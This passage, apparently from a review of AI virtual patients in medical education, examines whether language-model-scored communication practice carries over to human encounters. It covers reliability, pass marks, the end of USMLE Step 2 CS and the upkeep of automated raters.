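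Kyle Johnsen and colleagues (2007) came closer to testing conversation. Thirty-three second-year medical students interviewed a life-size virtual human and a trained actor, and received a score for interview skills each time. The overall scores correlated at 0.49. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.71, so the result rules out a correlation of zero but not a weak one. The interview score also combines asking the right questions with relating to the patient.

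The review includes no comparison of this kind for systems built on language models. Their developers have mostly tested whether the software marks a transcript as people would, which doesn't show whether the learner would have behaved the same way with a person. The older results are only a rough guide to the newer systems, because a language model can respond to a learner's wording and emotion in ways that a keyword system could not. This might make it better at measuring empathy, but the simulated patient might also be so easy to reassure that everyone scores well.

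### What training trials can establish

Many more studies have tested whether practice with a virtual patient helps learners, but these trials do not show whether its scores carry over to other patients. Suppose practice raises every learner's score with human actors by 0.09, whatever the learner scored with the software. The training works, but the virtual patient's scores could still contain no information about who communicates well. The scores could also rank learners perfectly even if practice had no effect.

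Haut and colleagues' SOPHIE trial compared 30 minutes of practice and feedback with 30 minutes of reading about the same skills. The MPathic-VR trial by Frederick Kron and colleagues (2017) assigned 210 second-year medical students to practice with virtual humans and 211 to a multimedia lesson. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 British medical students three months' access to a chatbot called SimPatient on top of their usual course, and compared them with 28 students who had the course alone. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) had students at two British schools try a voice-based virtual patient and a small-group session with an actor, in random order.

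| Trial | Learners | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHIE (Haut and colleagues) | 51 | Five human ratings of a conversation with an actor, 0 to 1 | Extra gain of 0.09 overall, 0.11 for Empower and 0.07 for Empathize |
| MPathic-VR (Kron and colleagues) | 421 | OSCE on advanced communication | Higher overall score than after the multimedia lesson |
| Empathy feedback (Foster and colleagues) | 70 | Coded replies to an actor, 0 to 6 | 2.91 with feedback, 2.20 with backstory, 2.27 for control; only the first two differed significantly |
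| SimPatient (Wang and colleagues) | 50 | OSCE communication station, relative to the pass mark | Gains of 10.96 and 6.11 points; difference not significant (p = 0.63) |
| AI and actor sessions (Tyrrell and colleagues) | 378 | Students' ratings of their own skills, 1 to 10 | Gains of 1.14 with AI and 1.50 with actors |

The SOPHIE result is the most relevant to serious-illness conversations because people scored the learners' conversations with human actors. The 95% confidence interval for the extra gain is 0.04 to 0.14.

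The starting scores complicate that estimate. The SOPHIE group rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and the control group from 0.59 to 0.65, so the groups finished only 0.02 apart, and the remaining 0.07 of the advantage is the gap between them at the start. A group that starts low partly by chance tends to rise even without better training. Researchers often deal with this by adjusting for each learner's first score:

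adjusted advantage = final gap + slope × starting gap

The slope is the share of the difference between two learners' first scores that persists in their second scores. The trial's model compares the two groups' gains, which assumes a slope of 1 and gives an advantage of 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09. A slope of 0.5 would reduce the advantage to 0.055. Haut and colleagues could estimate the slope from their existing data to show how much of the advantage remains.

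The learners also met their second actor on the same day as the training, and all three test cases concerned cancer. Two involved lung cancer, which the virtual patient also had. The trial therefore shows transfer from software to a person over a short time and between similar conversations. Haut and colleagues say that long-term effects and effects on real patients remain unknown. They did not compare practice using SOPHIE to practice with an actor, so the benefit may come from practice itself rather than anything specific to the software.

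The difference Foster and colleagues found, 2.91 versus 2.27, is less certain than it looks. The published abstract labels the figures beside the averages (0.16 to 0.22) as standard deviations, but they are probably standard errors, because both gaps would have been highly significant if students' scores had varied so little. If they are standard errors, students' scores typically varied by about one point, which is more than the effect of the feedback.

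SimPatient's result leaves open whether practice helps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains runs from −13.6 to 22.4 points. Students' scores had a standard deviation of about 22, so the software could have lowered their gains by 0.6 of a standard deviation or raised them by a full one. The groups faced different stations each year, with different scales, and the main comparison included the 13 of 50 students who did not fully follow the protocol.

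Tyrrell and colleagues measured how skilled students felt, and students knew which session they were rating. The actor session raised ratings by 0.36 points more than the AI session (95% confidence interval, 0.13 to 0.60), but both raised them by more than a point. The AI session cost about £33 per student, compared with £62 for the actor session. These costs are useful to a school planning its teaching budget, but self-reported empathy is weakly linked to observed empathy, which is a reason not to treat the gains as evidence of better conversations.

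Other research in this area has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues cite a systematic review of 11 studies, most of which measured satisfaction or self-assessed skill. Only a minority used examiners or blinded raters.

### Using a training trial to test the score

A training trial in which learners talk with a virtual patient and then with a person already has most of what is needed to test whether scores carry over. Researchers would also have to save each learner's score from the virtual encounter and correlate it with human ratings of later encounters with human patients. In the SOPHIE trial, they would score the 26 learners' practice conversations and compare the results with the learners' scores in the second actor encounter.

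With 26 learners, the answer would be very imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68. There would also be a problem with the number of conversations. In the earlier invented example, a single conversation with one rater had a generalizability coefficient of 0.20. If software and actors measured exactly the same skill, one conversation with each would then produce an expected correlation of

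√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.20.

With eight virtual and eight human encounters, each set of scores would have a reliability coefficient of 0.67, and the expected correlation between the two sets would also be 0.67. A trial that compares one virtual encounter with one human encounter could easily find almost no relationship between the scores, even if the measure is good.

SimPatient's trial contains a striking example. Each student took one communication station in the first year and another in the second, both in the normal human-run OSCE. The average change was 7.93 points with a standard deviation of 31.6, while the scores themselves had standard deviations of 22.8 and 22.2. Those three figures are compatible only with a correlation of about 0.01 between a student's two scores:

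r = (22.8² + 22.2² − 31.6²) ÷ (2 × 22.8 × 22.2) ≈ 0.01

With 50 students, the true correlation between the two stations could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.29. Wang and colleagues report alphas of 0.88 and 0.84 for the stations, so scores were consistent within each one, but the first station was still not a useful predictor of the second. No virtual patient could be expected to predict the second station better than a human examination did.

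A better design would give every learner several virtual and several human encounters before any training, with no feedback in between. The order should vary between learners, and the two sets should use different cases so that learners can't reuse what they learned about a case. Human raters who do not know the virtual scores should score the encounters with actors. If the same automated rater scored both sets, its bias toward a particular way of speaking would raise the correlation between the scores without reflecting the learner's effect on people.

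Researchers can also use the human encounters as a benchmark by splitting them into two halves and correlating the scores. If four human cases correlate at 0.50 with the other four, and four virtual cases correlate with those same four at 0.45, the virtual cases predict nearly as well as the human ones, though 0.45 might look disappointing without the benchmark.

Researchers should calculate these correlations separately for each training group and time point, because the rise in scores after training would inflate a pooled correlation. They should also repeat Campbell and Fiske's comparison for the subscales, using software and actors as the two methods. Empathize scores with software should predict Empathize scores with actors better than they predict Empower scores.

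After training, the team can repeat the encounters to check whether virtual scores still have the same relationship to scores with actors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group's average rises from 0.50 to 0.70 with the virtual patient and from 0.55 to 0.60 with actors. The virtual scores would overstate the improvement, probably because the learners had adapted to the software. A school that relied on the old relationship would then overestimate how well students who had practiced would score with actors. Only a trial that includes a group that does not practice on the software can separate this adaptation from the effect of taking the test twice.

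Comparing learners' gains seems like a natural shortcut, but gains are less reliable than scores. If the first and second scores have the same spread and the same reliability R, and correlate at r, then

reliability of the gain = (R − r) ÷ (1 − r)

With a reliability of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.30, the gain has a reliability of only 0.29.

This helps explain a result from Mexico. In *Generative AI–Assisted Simulation Training Is Associated with Higher Post-Intervention Diagnostic Communication Scores*, García-García, N'guessan-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) had students deliver diagnoses of diabetes, obesity and breast cancer to human actors before and after 30 practice conversations with ChatGPT. Average scores rose by 24 to 36 points on a scale from 24 to 120, but a student's gain in one scenario was only weakly associated with the gain in another. The students may have learned something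 specific to each diagnosis, or noise in the gains may have hidden a general improvement. Because the study had no control group, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from practice. In an earlier randomized trial by the same group, the benefit of adding AI practice to conventional training was uncertain.

### Evidence on empowerment scores

There is little evidence that empowerment scores carry over to real patients. None of the studies above links an empowerment score from a virtual patient to how a real patient later felt or took part in decisions. Tamblyn and colleagues' examination scored communication as a whole. Complaints about doctors are also a poor measure of empowerment, because a patient who never learned of other options has no reason to complain.

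Fiscella and colleagues' study comes nearest, because autonomy support overlaps with empowerment. Its five statements cover options, confidence and encouragement to ask questions. The 3E rubric's Empower items also cover encouragement to ask questions, but not options. The correlation between scores from covert actors and real patients was only 0.30, even though the actors were human and visited the physician's own clinic. There is no reason to assume a virtual patient's scores would agree more closely with those of real patients.

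The actors may not have rated autonomy support separately from their general impression, since their ratings on that scale correlated at 0.89 with their ratings on a broader questionnaire about patient-centeredness. Real patients seem to do something similar. In Sattler, Merrell and colleagues' *Actual and Standardized Patient Evaluations of Medical Students' Skills* (2017), patients' answers about trust and about whether the student discussed treatment each correlated at about 0.89 with whether they would recommend the student. Patients may credit a student with discussing treatment because they like the student, or they may like the student for discussing it.

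Shared decision-making is even harder to study through patients' ratings. In the study of 32 family physicians, these ratings did not differ significantly between physicians. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, and finding any that exist would require many patients per physician.

Of the three skills, SOPHIE had its largest effect on Empower, with an extra gain of 0.11 (95% confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.17). The SOPHIE group rose from 0.41 to 0.58 and the control group from 0.49 to 0.55, so unequal starting scores complicate this estimate as they do the overall result. Even if the estimate is accurate, it shows only that learners asked permission, checked understanding and made room for questions more often with an actor playing a patient. Whether patients with cancer would leave such a conversation with a greater sense of control is untested.

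Testing whether virtual-patient scores carry over to real patients would take a large but feasible study. Clinicians would complete eight virtual conversations, and their real patients would fill in the Patient Enablement Instrument after ordinary visits. If differences between clinicians account for 7% of the variation in patients' answers, as in Fiscella and colleagues' ratings, 30 patients per clinician would give a reliability of 0.69. With a reliability of 0.67 for the virtual scores and a true correlation of 0.50, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.34. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 65 clinicians and nearly 2,000 questionnaires, fewer than half as many as Fiscella and colleagues collected.

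## Deciding what a score may be used for

Schools will give learners communication scores long before anyone has compared virtual-patient scores with real patients' ratings. Until then, the evidence a school needs depends on the stakes, and practice feedback needs the least. To follow one learner's progress, a school has to know how much the score varies by chance. To compare two groups, it can tolerate large errors in individual scores as long as they don't favor one group. To fail a learner, it needs a precise score, a defensible pass mark, and evidence that low scorers would also do badly with other patients.

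### How much error one score carries

The standard error of measurement converts a reliability coefficient into points on the scale. It estimates how far a learner's scores on equivalent tests would typically fall from his or her own long-run average:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 and a reliability of 0.75, their standard error is 0.12 × √0.25, or 0.06. That standard deviation is within the range of those in the SOPHIE trial's two groups. About 95% of a learner's scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.12, of the learner's average. A learner who scores 0.47 could therefore have a long-run average from about 0.35 to 0.59.

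A change is harder to pin down than a level, because the first score and the second both contain error. The smallest change that stands out from error is

1.96 × √2 × standard error = 1.96 × 1.41 × 0.06 ≈ 0.17.

Users of SOPHIE 2.0 gained 0.068 on average, well under half the 0.17 needed to distinguish a real change in one person's score from measurement error. Even if every user had truly improved by exactly 0.068, with a standard error of 0.06 about 21% would have scored lower the second time, and only about 12% would have gained more than 0.17. Someone who used these scores to tell individual users whether they had improved would often have been wrong.

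The same gain is easy to detect in the group average. Hasan and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.098 for 59 people, which implies a standard error of about 0.015, so the average gain is more than four times its standard error. The interval also implies that individual gains had a standard deviation of about 0.115. If error caused all of that spread, a single score would have a standard error of about 0.08, and a learner's score would have to change by 0.23 to stand out from error. If some users really did gain more than others, the error would be smaller. This estimate leaves out a rater's steady liking for one learner's style, which cancels out of the gain.

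The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. The table keeps the standard deviation at 0.12.

| Reliability | Standard error | Band around one score | Change needed in one learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.04 | ±0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | ±0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | ±0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | ±0.21 | 0.30 |

The SOPHIE trial's 0.88 measures agreement between raters and leaves out differences between cases. A school that tracks a learner's progress normally uses a different patient each time, so with a threshold of 0.12 it would often mistake a move from a hard case to an easy one for progress. The formula therefore needs a generalizability coefficient, such as the 0.20 for one case and one rater in the earlier invented example.

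The smallest gain a school can detect in one person is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations. To detect a gain of 0.068, a school would need about six conversations before the training and six after it if one conversation had a reliability of 0.75, or about 20 before and 20 after if it had a reliability of 0.20.

Comparing groups precisely requires more learners rather than more conversations with each one. If gains vary as much as they did among SOPHIE 2.0 users, a trial needs about 45 learners per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.068 between the groups' average gains, and about 230 per group to detect a difference of 0.03. Larger groups don't reduce errors that consistently favor one group. If one group gets easier cases, or the supplier updates the rating model between the two groups' tests, adding learners will make the wrong answer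 look more precise without correcting it.

### Where to put the pass mark

Examiners can choose a pass mark, or cut score, by deciding in advance that 60% is enough, but this ignores how hard the stations are. Borderline regression ties the mark to judgments about actual performances. At each station, the examiner fills in the scoring form and separately gives an overall grade, for example 1 for a clear fail, 2 for borderline, 3 for a clear pass and 4 for excellent. An analyst then fits a straight line through all the learners' scores plotted against their grades. The pass mark is the score on the line at the borderline grade. If the line is

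score = 0.20 + 0.12 × grade,

the pass mark is 0.20 + 0.24, or 0.44. A learner with 0.47 passes by 0.03, which is half of the standard error of 0.06.

The older borderline group method averages the scores of the learners whom examiners graded as borderline. That can be only a few people, whereas the regression uses every learner's score. Canada's licensing examination used the borderline group method, according to Boulet, Smee and colleagues (2009) in *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions*. Its physician examiners sat in the room and judged each performance as a whole. The two American licensing examinations, in which the actors did most of the scoring, periodically held separate standard-setting exercises.

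Examiners can also use pass marks to make rough comparisons between scores from different stations. In the SimPatient trial, both communication stations had pass marks set by borderline regression, and Wang and colleagues expressed each student's score as its distance from the pass mark. They warn that this doesn't fully correct for differences in difficulty or examiner strictness.

When a model scores the conversations, people still have to supply the overall grades. If the model gave both, an overly harsh model would produce too demanding a pass mark, and the regression would not reveal the error. The conversations people grade also have to be ones the model has scored, because a pass mark based on human scores can't be carried over to a rater with a different severity. Schools can check the pass mark against outside evidence. *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective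 Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* compares one school's pass marks with nine other measures, including ratings from clinical placements.

### How often a decision would come out the same

Measurement error can change whether a learner near the pass mark passes or fails. Suppose scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the pass mark is 0.44, so about 18% of learners fail. If the reliability is 0.75 and scores follow a bell curve, about 85% of learners would get the same result on an equivalent second test. Most of that agreement comes from learners who pass comfortably. Kappa is only 0.50, and about two in five of those who failed would pass the second test without having improved. If the reliability were 0.20, as it might be for a single conversation, nearly three quarters of those who failed would pass the second test.

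Extra attempts make learners below the standard more likely to pass. If the standard is 0.44 and the standard error is 0.06, a learner whose long-run average is 0.38 has a 16% chance of passing on one attempt and a 41% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Rules that require a pass on every part have the opposite effect. A learner with an 84% chance of passing each of three parts has only a 59% chance of passing all three if the errors are independent. *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules* (Onishi, Park and colleagues, 2018) examined such rules using three years of results from Japan's certification examination for family physicians. The 251 candidates were scored on a written test, a portfolio of their work, and six stations with actors, where a physician rated them and the actors rated their communication.

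When candidates had to pass all four parts separately, the consistency of the pass-fail decisions was 0.33 (kappa). When a strong part could make up for a weak one, the reliability coefficient for the scores was 0.86. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because the two statistics measure different things. The team had to simulate the decisions because the examining body does not publish its pass marks.

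The communication ratings were the least reliable part of the exam, with an absolute reliability coefficient of 0.50 to 0.60 depending on the year. The ratings had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so at a reliability of 0.54 the standard error of measurement is about 9 points. A separate pass mark for communication protects patients from knowledgeable doctors who treat people badly, but six stations are too few to apply it fairly to candidates near the mark.

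### The rise and end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), made conversations with actors a condition of practicing medicine in the United States. Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, trace the exam to 1916, when the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) had candidates examine real patients. Studies in the late 1950s found that results on this bedside test depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, and the board dropped it in 1964. In 1998, graduates of foreign medical schools began having to pass a test with actors before training in the United States. Of the 3% who failed, four in five failed because of poor spoken English, poor interpersonal skills or both.

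Step 2 CS extended the requirement to American graduates in 2004. At one of five centers, examinees saw 12 actors for up to 15 minutes each, with 10 minutes after each encounter to write a note. Physicians scored the notes, and the actors scored everything else, including communication and interpersonal skills. Examinees had to pass the clinical, communication and spoken English parts in a single sitting.

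NBME researchers Raymond, Swygert and Kahraman (2011), in *Measurement precision for repeat examinees on a standardized patient examination*, calculated individual standard errors for the communication scores of about 60,000 people who took the test once and 5,000 who repeated it. Across most of the scale, the errors were about the same for both groups, and they were the same for American and foreign graduates. Results from examinations of similar design suggest that the test's 12 cases gave moderate reliability. With 12 stations, the six-station Japanese examination would have a reliability coefficient between 0.67 and 0.75, and the coefficient for the 14-station test that Baig and colleagues studied would fall from 0.62 to 0.58.

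People who failed typically scored much higher on the second attempt. Raymond and colleagues conclude that unusually large measurement errors probably weren't the reason. Ordinary errors could still explain some of the gain, because many of those who fail have scored below their actual skill. If 5% of examinees fail a test with a reliability of 0.70, about 60% of those who fail would pass an equivalent test with no improvement in skill.

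A 5% failure rate is realistic. In 2019, 95% of examinees from American and Canadian MD-granting medical schools passed on their first attempt, according to a 2021 Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) report, *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*. By then the fee was $1,300 for American graduates and $1,600 for foreign ones, and many also paid for flights and hotels. Lehman and Guercio (2013), in *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, argued that the high pass rate made the examination poor value for this money. Tsichlis and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost over $1.1 million to identify one American student who failed more than once. They also fault the examination for giving little useful feedback. In 2016, more than 16,000 people signed a student-led petition to end the examination.

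There was little evidence that the scores predicted anything. Tsichlis and colleagues found two NBME studies that compared the scores with later ratings of the same people as internal medicine residents. Communication scores correlated with those ratings, but the researchers themselves called the correlation "relatively weak", and data-gathering scores did not correlate with the ratings. The stronger evidence on complaints came from Canada's examination, which used physician examiners.

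Defenders replied that the examination changed medical schools. Boulet and colleagues, three of whom worked for bodies that ran such examinations, report that many schools revised their teaching because of it, and that it identified people whose weaknesses the written tests had missed. The commentary *Can We Increase the Value and Decrease the Cost of Clinical Skills Assessment?* (2018) opposed abolishing the examination but agreed with students that it should cost less and give more feedback, and that its validity needed more research. An association of clinical skills teachers, quoted in *Perceived Utility of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination*, warned that without the examination schools would value clinical skills less and the country would lose a common standard.

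Testing stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The sponsors formally suspended the examination in May and promised a better one within 12 to 18 months. On January 26, 2021, USMLE (2021) announced that it had no plans to bring the examination back. The sponsors had considered an online version, but the AAMC reports that it would have left out the physical examination, raised problems with connections, supervision and fair access, and saved little money. In USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), one official said that the pandemic, cost and doubts about value had all contributed to the decision and that no single factor had determined it.

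No equivalent national examination has replaced Step 2 CS. Step 1 now has more questions about communication and Step 3 still has computer-based cases, but these test whether doctors know what to say, not whether they can say it to someone. Foreign graduates now take the Occupational English Test, which covers communication with patients. Because its pass rates are similar to those of Step 2 CS, Tsichlis and colleagues suggest that Step 2 CS worked largely as an English test. This is weak evidence, since different people may have failed each examination. The corresponding examination for osteopathic physicians ended soon after Step 2 CS, and medical schools in Florida responded by setting up a shared assessment, *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative*.

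Elsewhere the responsibility fell to individual schools. Rachel Yudkowsky of the University of Illinois told the AAMC that schools have trouble failing their own students. Virtual patients would remove the travel and most of the cost of a national test, but they would not by themselves answer the objections that nearly everyone passes and that scores predict later work poorly.

### Sending only the disagreements to people

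A school that runs its own tests often has one examiner at each station, and a second would double the work. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, tested a language model as the second rater, with experts settling only the disagreements. They used 240 encounters from a final examination in history taking, covering six cases and 8,405 checklist items. An examiner had scored each item live, and a DeepSeek model scored it again from the transcript.

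The model and the examiner gave the same score on 7,523 items (89.5%), and the procedure accepted those scores automatically. Three experts, who saw neither score, rescored the other 882. At least two of the three agreed on 818 items, and their decision matched the model's score on 65.5% of these and the examiner's on 27.9%. Much of the difference came from the examiner's leniency. Of the items to which the experts gave no credit, the model had also given none to 69.3%, and the examiner to only 26.1%.

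These percentages cover only the disputed items, so they make the examiners look worse than they were. When the accepted items are included, the examiners were right about 92% of the time and the model about 96%. Even so, the experts' corrections changed the grade band for 29.2% of students compared with the examiners' scores alone, and for 19.2% compared with the model's.

Automatic acceptance is safe only if the examiner and the model rarely make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues had experts check 752 of the accepted scores, and the experts confirmed 99.1% of them. At that rate, about 70 of the 7,523 accepted scores would be wrong, or roughly one for every three or four students.

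The team estimates that the procedure reduced expert review by about 90%, since experts saw only a tenth of the items. But three experts scored each disputed item, making 2,646 decisions in total. That is about 70% fewer than one additional human rater would make by scoring all 8,405 items, not counting the audit. Compared with the usual single examiner, the procedure takes more work but produces better grades.

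The main weakness is the reference, because the experts worked from the same kind of transcript as the model, while the examiner had been in the room. If the transcription software missed a student's question, the examiner would be right to give credit for it, and the experts and the model, working only from the transcript, would be right not to. This may explain some of the apparent leniency. Feng and colleagues therefore say that replacing a second human rater would require a reference that does not depend on transcripts. Experts could watch recordings of a sample of the disputed items to find out how often transcription errors caused the disagreement.

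Two other models, one of which a school could run on its own computers, matched the experts on only about half of the items. The saving would be smaller for communication, because in earlier work models and educators gave the same mark on a five-point interview scale less than half the time. A rule that sent every difference to experts would therefore send most of the form. A school could limit review to differences of two points or more, but it would then have to audit the one-point differences as well.

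### Upkeep after launch

A supplier can replace a model overnight, whereas an actor who has learned a case changes slowly. Changing a model's settings can also affect its scores. In Hasan and colleagues' comparison, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the average error against the human ratings from 0.106 to 0.126 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.115 to 0.154 for GPT-5-mini. Newer models are not necessarily safer, as GPT-4.1's lead on Be Explicit showed.

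A shift in severity does the most damage when the pass mark is fixed. With the invented scores above, a new version that rated everyone 0.05 lower would raise the failure rate from 18% to 31%, even though no learner's skill had declined.

A school should therefore use the same version of the model, settings and instructions throughout an examination or study, as Wang and colleagues did with SimPatient, and record the version beside every score. It also needs an archive of perhaps 100 conversations with trusted human scores, including poor performances and learners with a range of accents. Before changing versions, staff should score the archive with both the old and the new one. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.08, 100 conversations will measure the average shift to within about 0.016. Staff should also check the ranking of learners and count the pass-fail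 results that change, because errors in both directions can cancel in the average.

To follow one learner across a version change, staff can rescore the old transcripts with the new rater, which takes little work. Rescoring can't correct for a change in the virtual patient, because the learner was replying to the old version. A new patient model needs another round of scripted conversations, and scores from before and after the change can't be assumed comparable without evidence. Haut and colleagues designed SOPHIE to depend less on any particular language model, but they have not tested how well it works with others.

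Audits have to cover learners who pass as well as those who fail. The osteopathic licensing examination offers a precedent from before automated scoring. Boulet and colleagues report that its staff scored a large share of encounters twice, regularly checked how strict each rater was, and reviewed the performance of every failing candidate. With a pass mark of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.06, a school could have a person read the conversations of everyone who scored below 0.50 (about a third of the learners in the invented example) and a random sample of the rest. The readers should score each conversation before they see the model's score.

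Appeals can correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes, because learners don't appeal against a pass. A learner who appeals should be able to compare the transcript with the recording, and someone who doesn't know the first score should rate the conversation again. This review can correct a rating mistake or restore a sentence missing from the transcript, but it can't show whether the learner would have done better with other patients, so a learner who fails narrowly needs more cases. The school should also record whether successful appeals come disproportionately from particular groups of learners, which would point to a fault in the rater or the transcription.

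### A checklist by use

The uses are ordered by how seriously a mistake would harm the learner. A school can start with practice and collect evidence for the other uses as it goes, similar to the staged release Gin and colleagues propose for such systems.

| Use | Evidence to have first | How to read the score | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Clinicians have read a sample of conversations and comments and found the advice sound | As a suggestion about what to try next; keep it out of the learner's record | Let learners report bad advice; reread a sample each term |
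| Following one learner | A study of several cases that gives the standard error; cases of similar difficulty | Average several conversations; ignore changes smaller than the detectable change | Keep one version, or rescore old transcripts after a change |
| Comparing groups | Enough learners; the same mix of cases and the same version for each group; a control group for any claim about training | As an average difference with its confidence interval; draw no conclusions about individuals | Have people score a sample from each group to look for bias |
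| Pass or fail | An absolute coefficient of about 0.80 across varied cases; a pass mark based on human judgments; similar accuracy for different groups of learners; agreement with the same learners' scores in human encounters | Never from one conversation; a person decides every fail and every result close to the mark | Fix the version; audit passes and fails; offer appeals and further cases |
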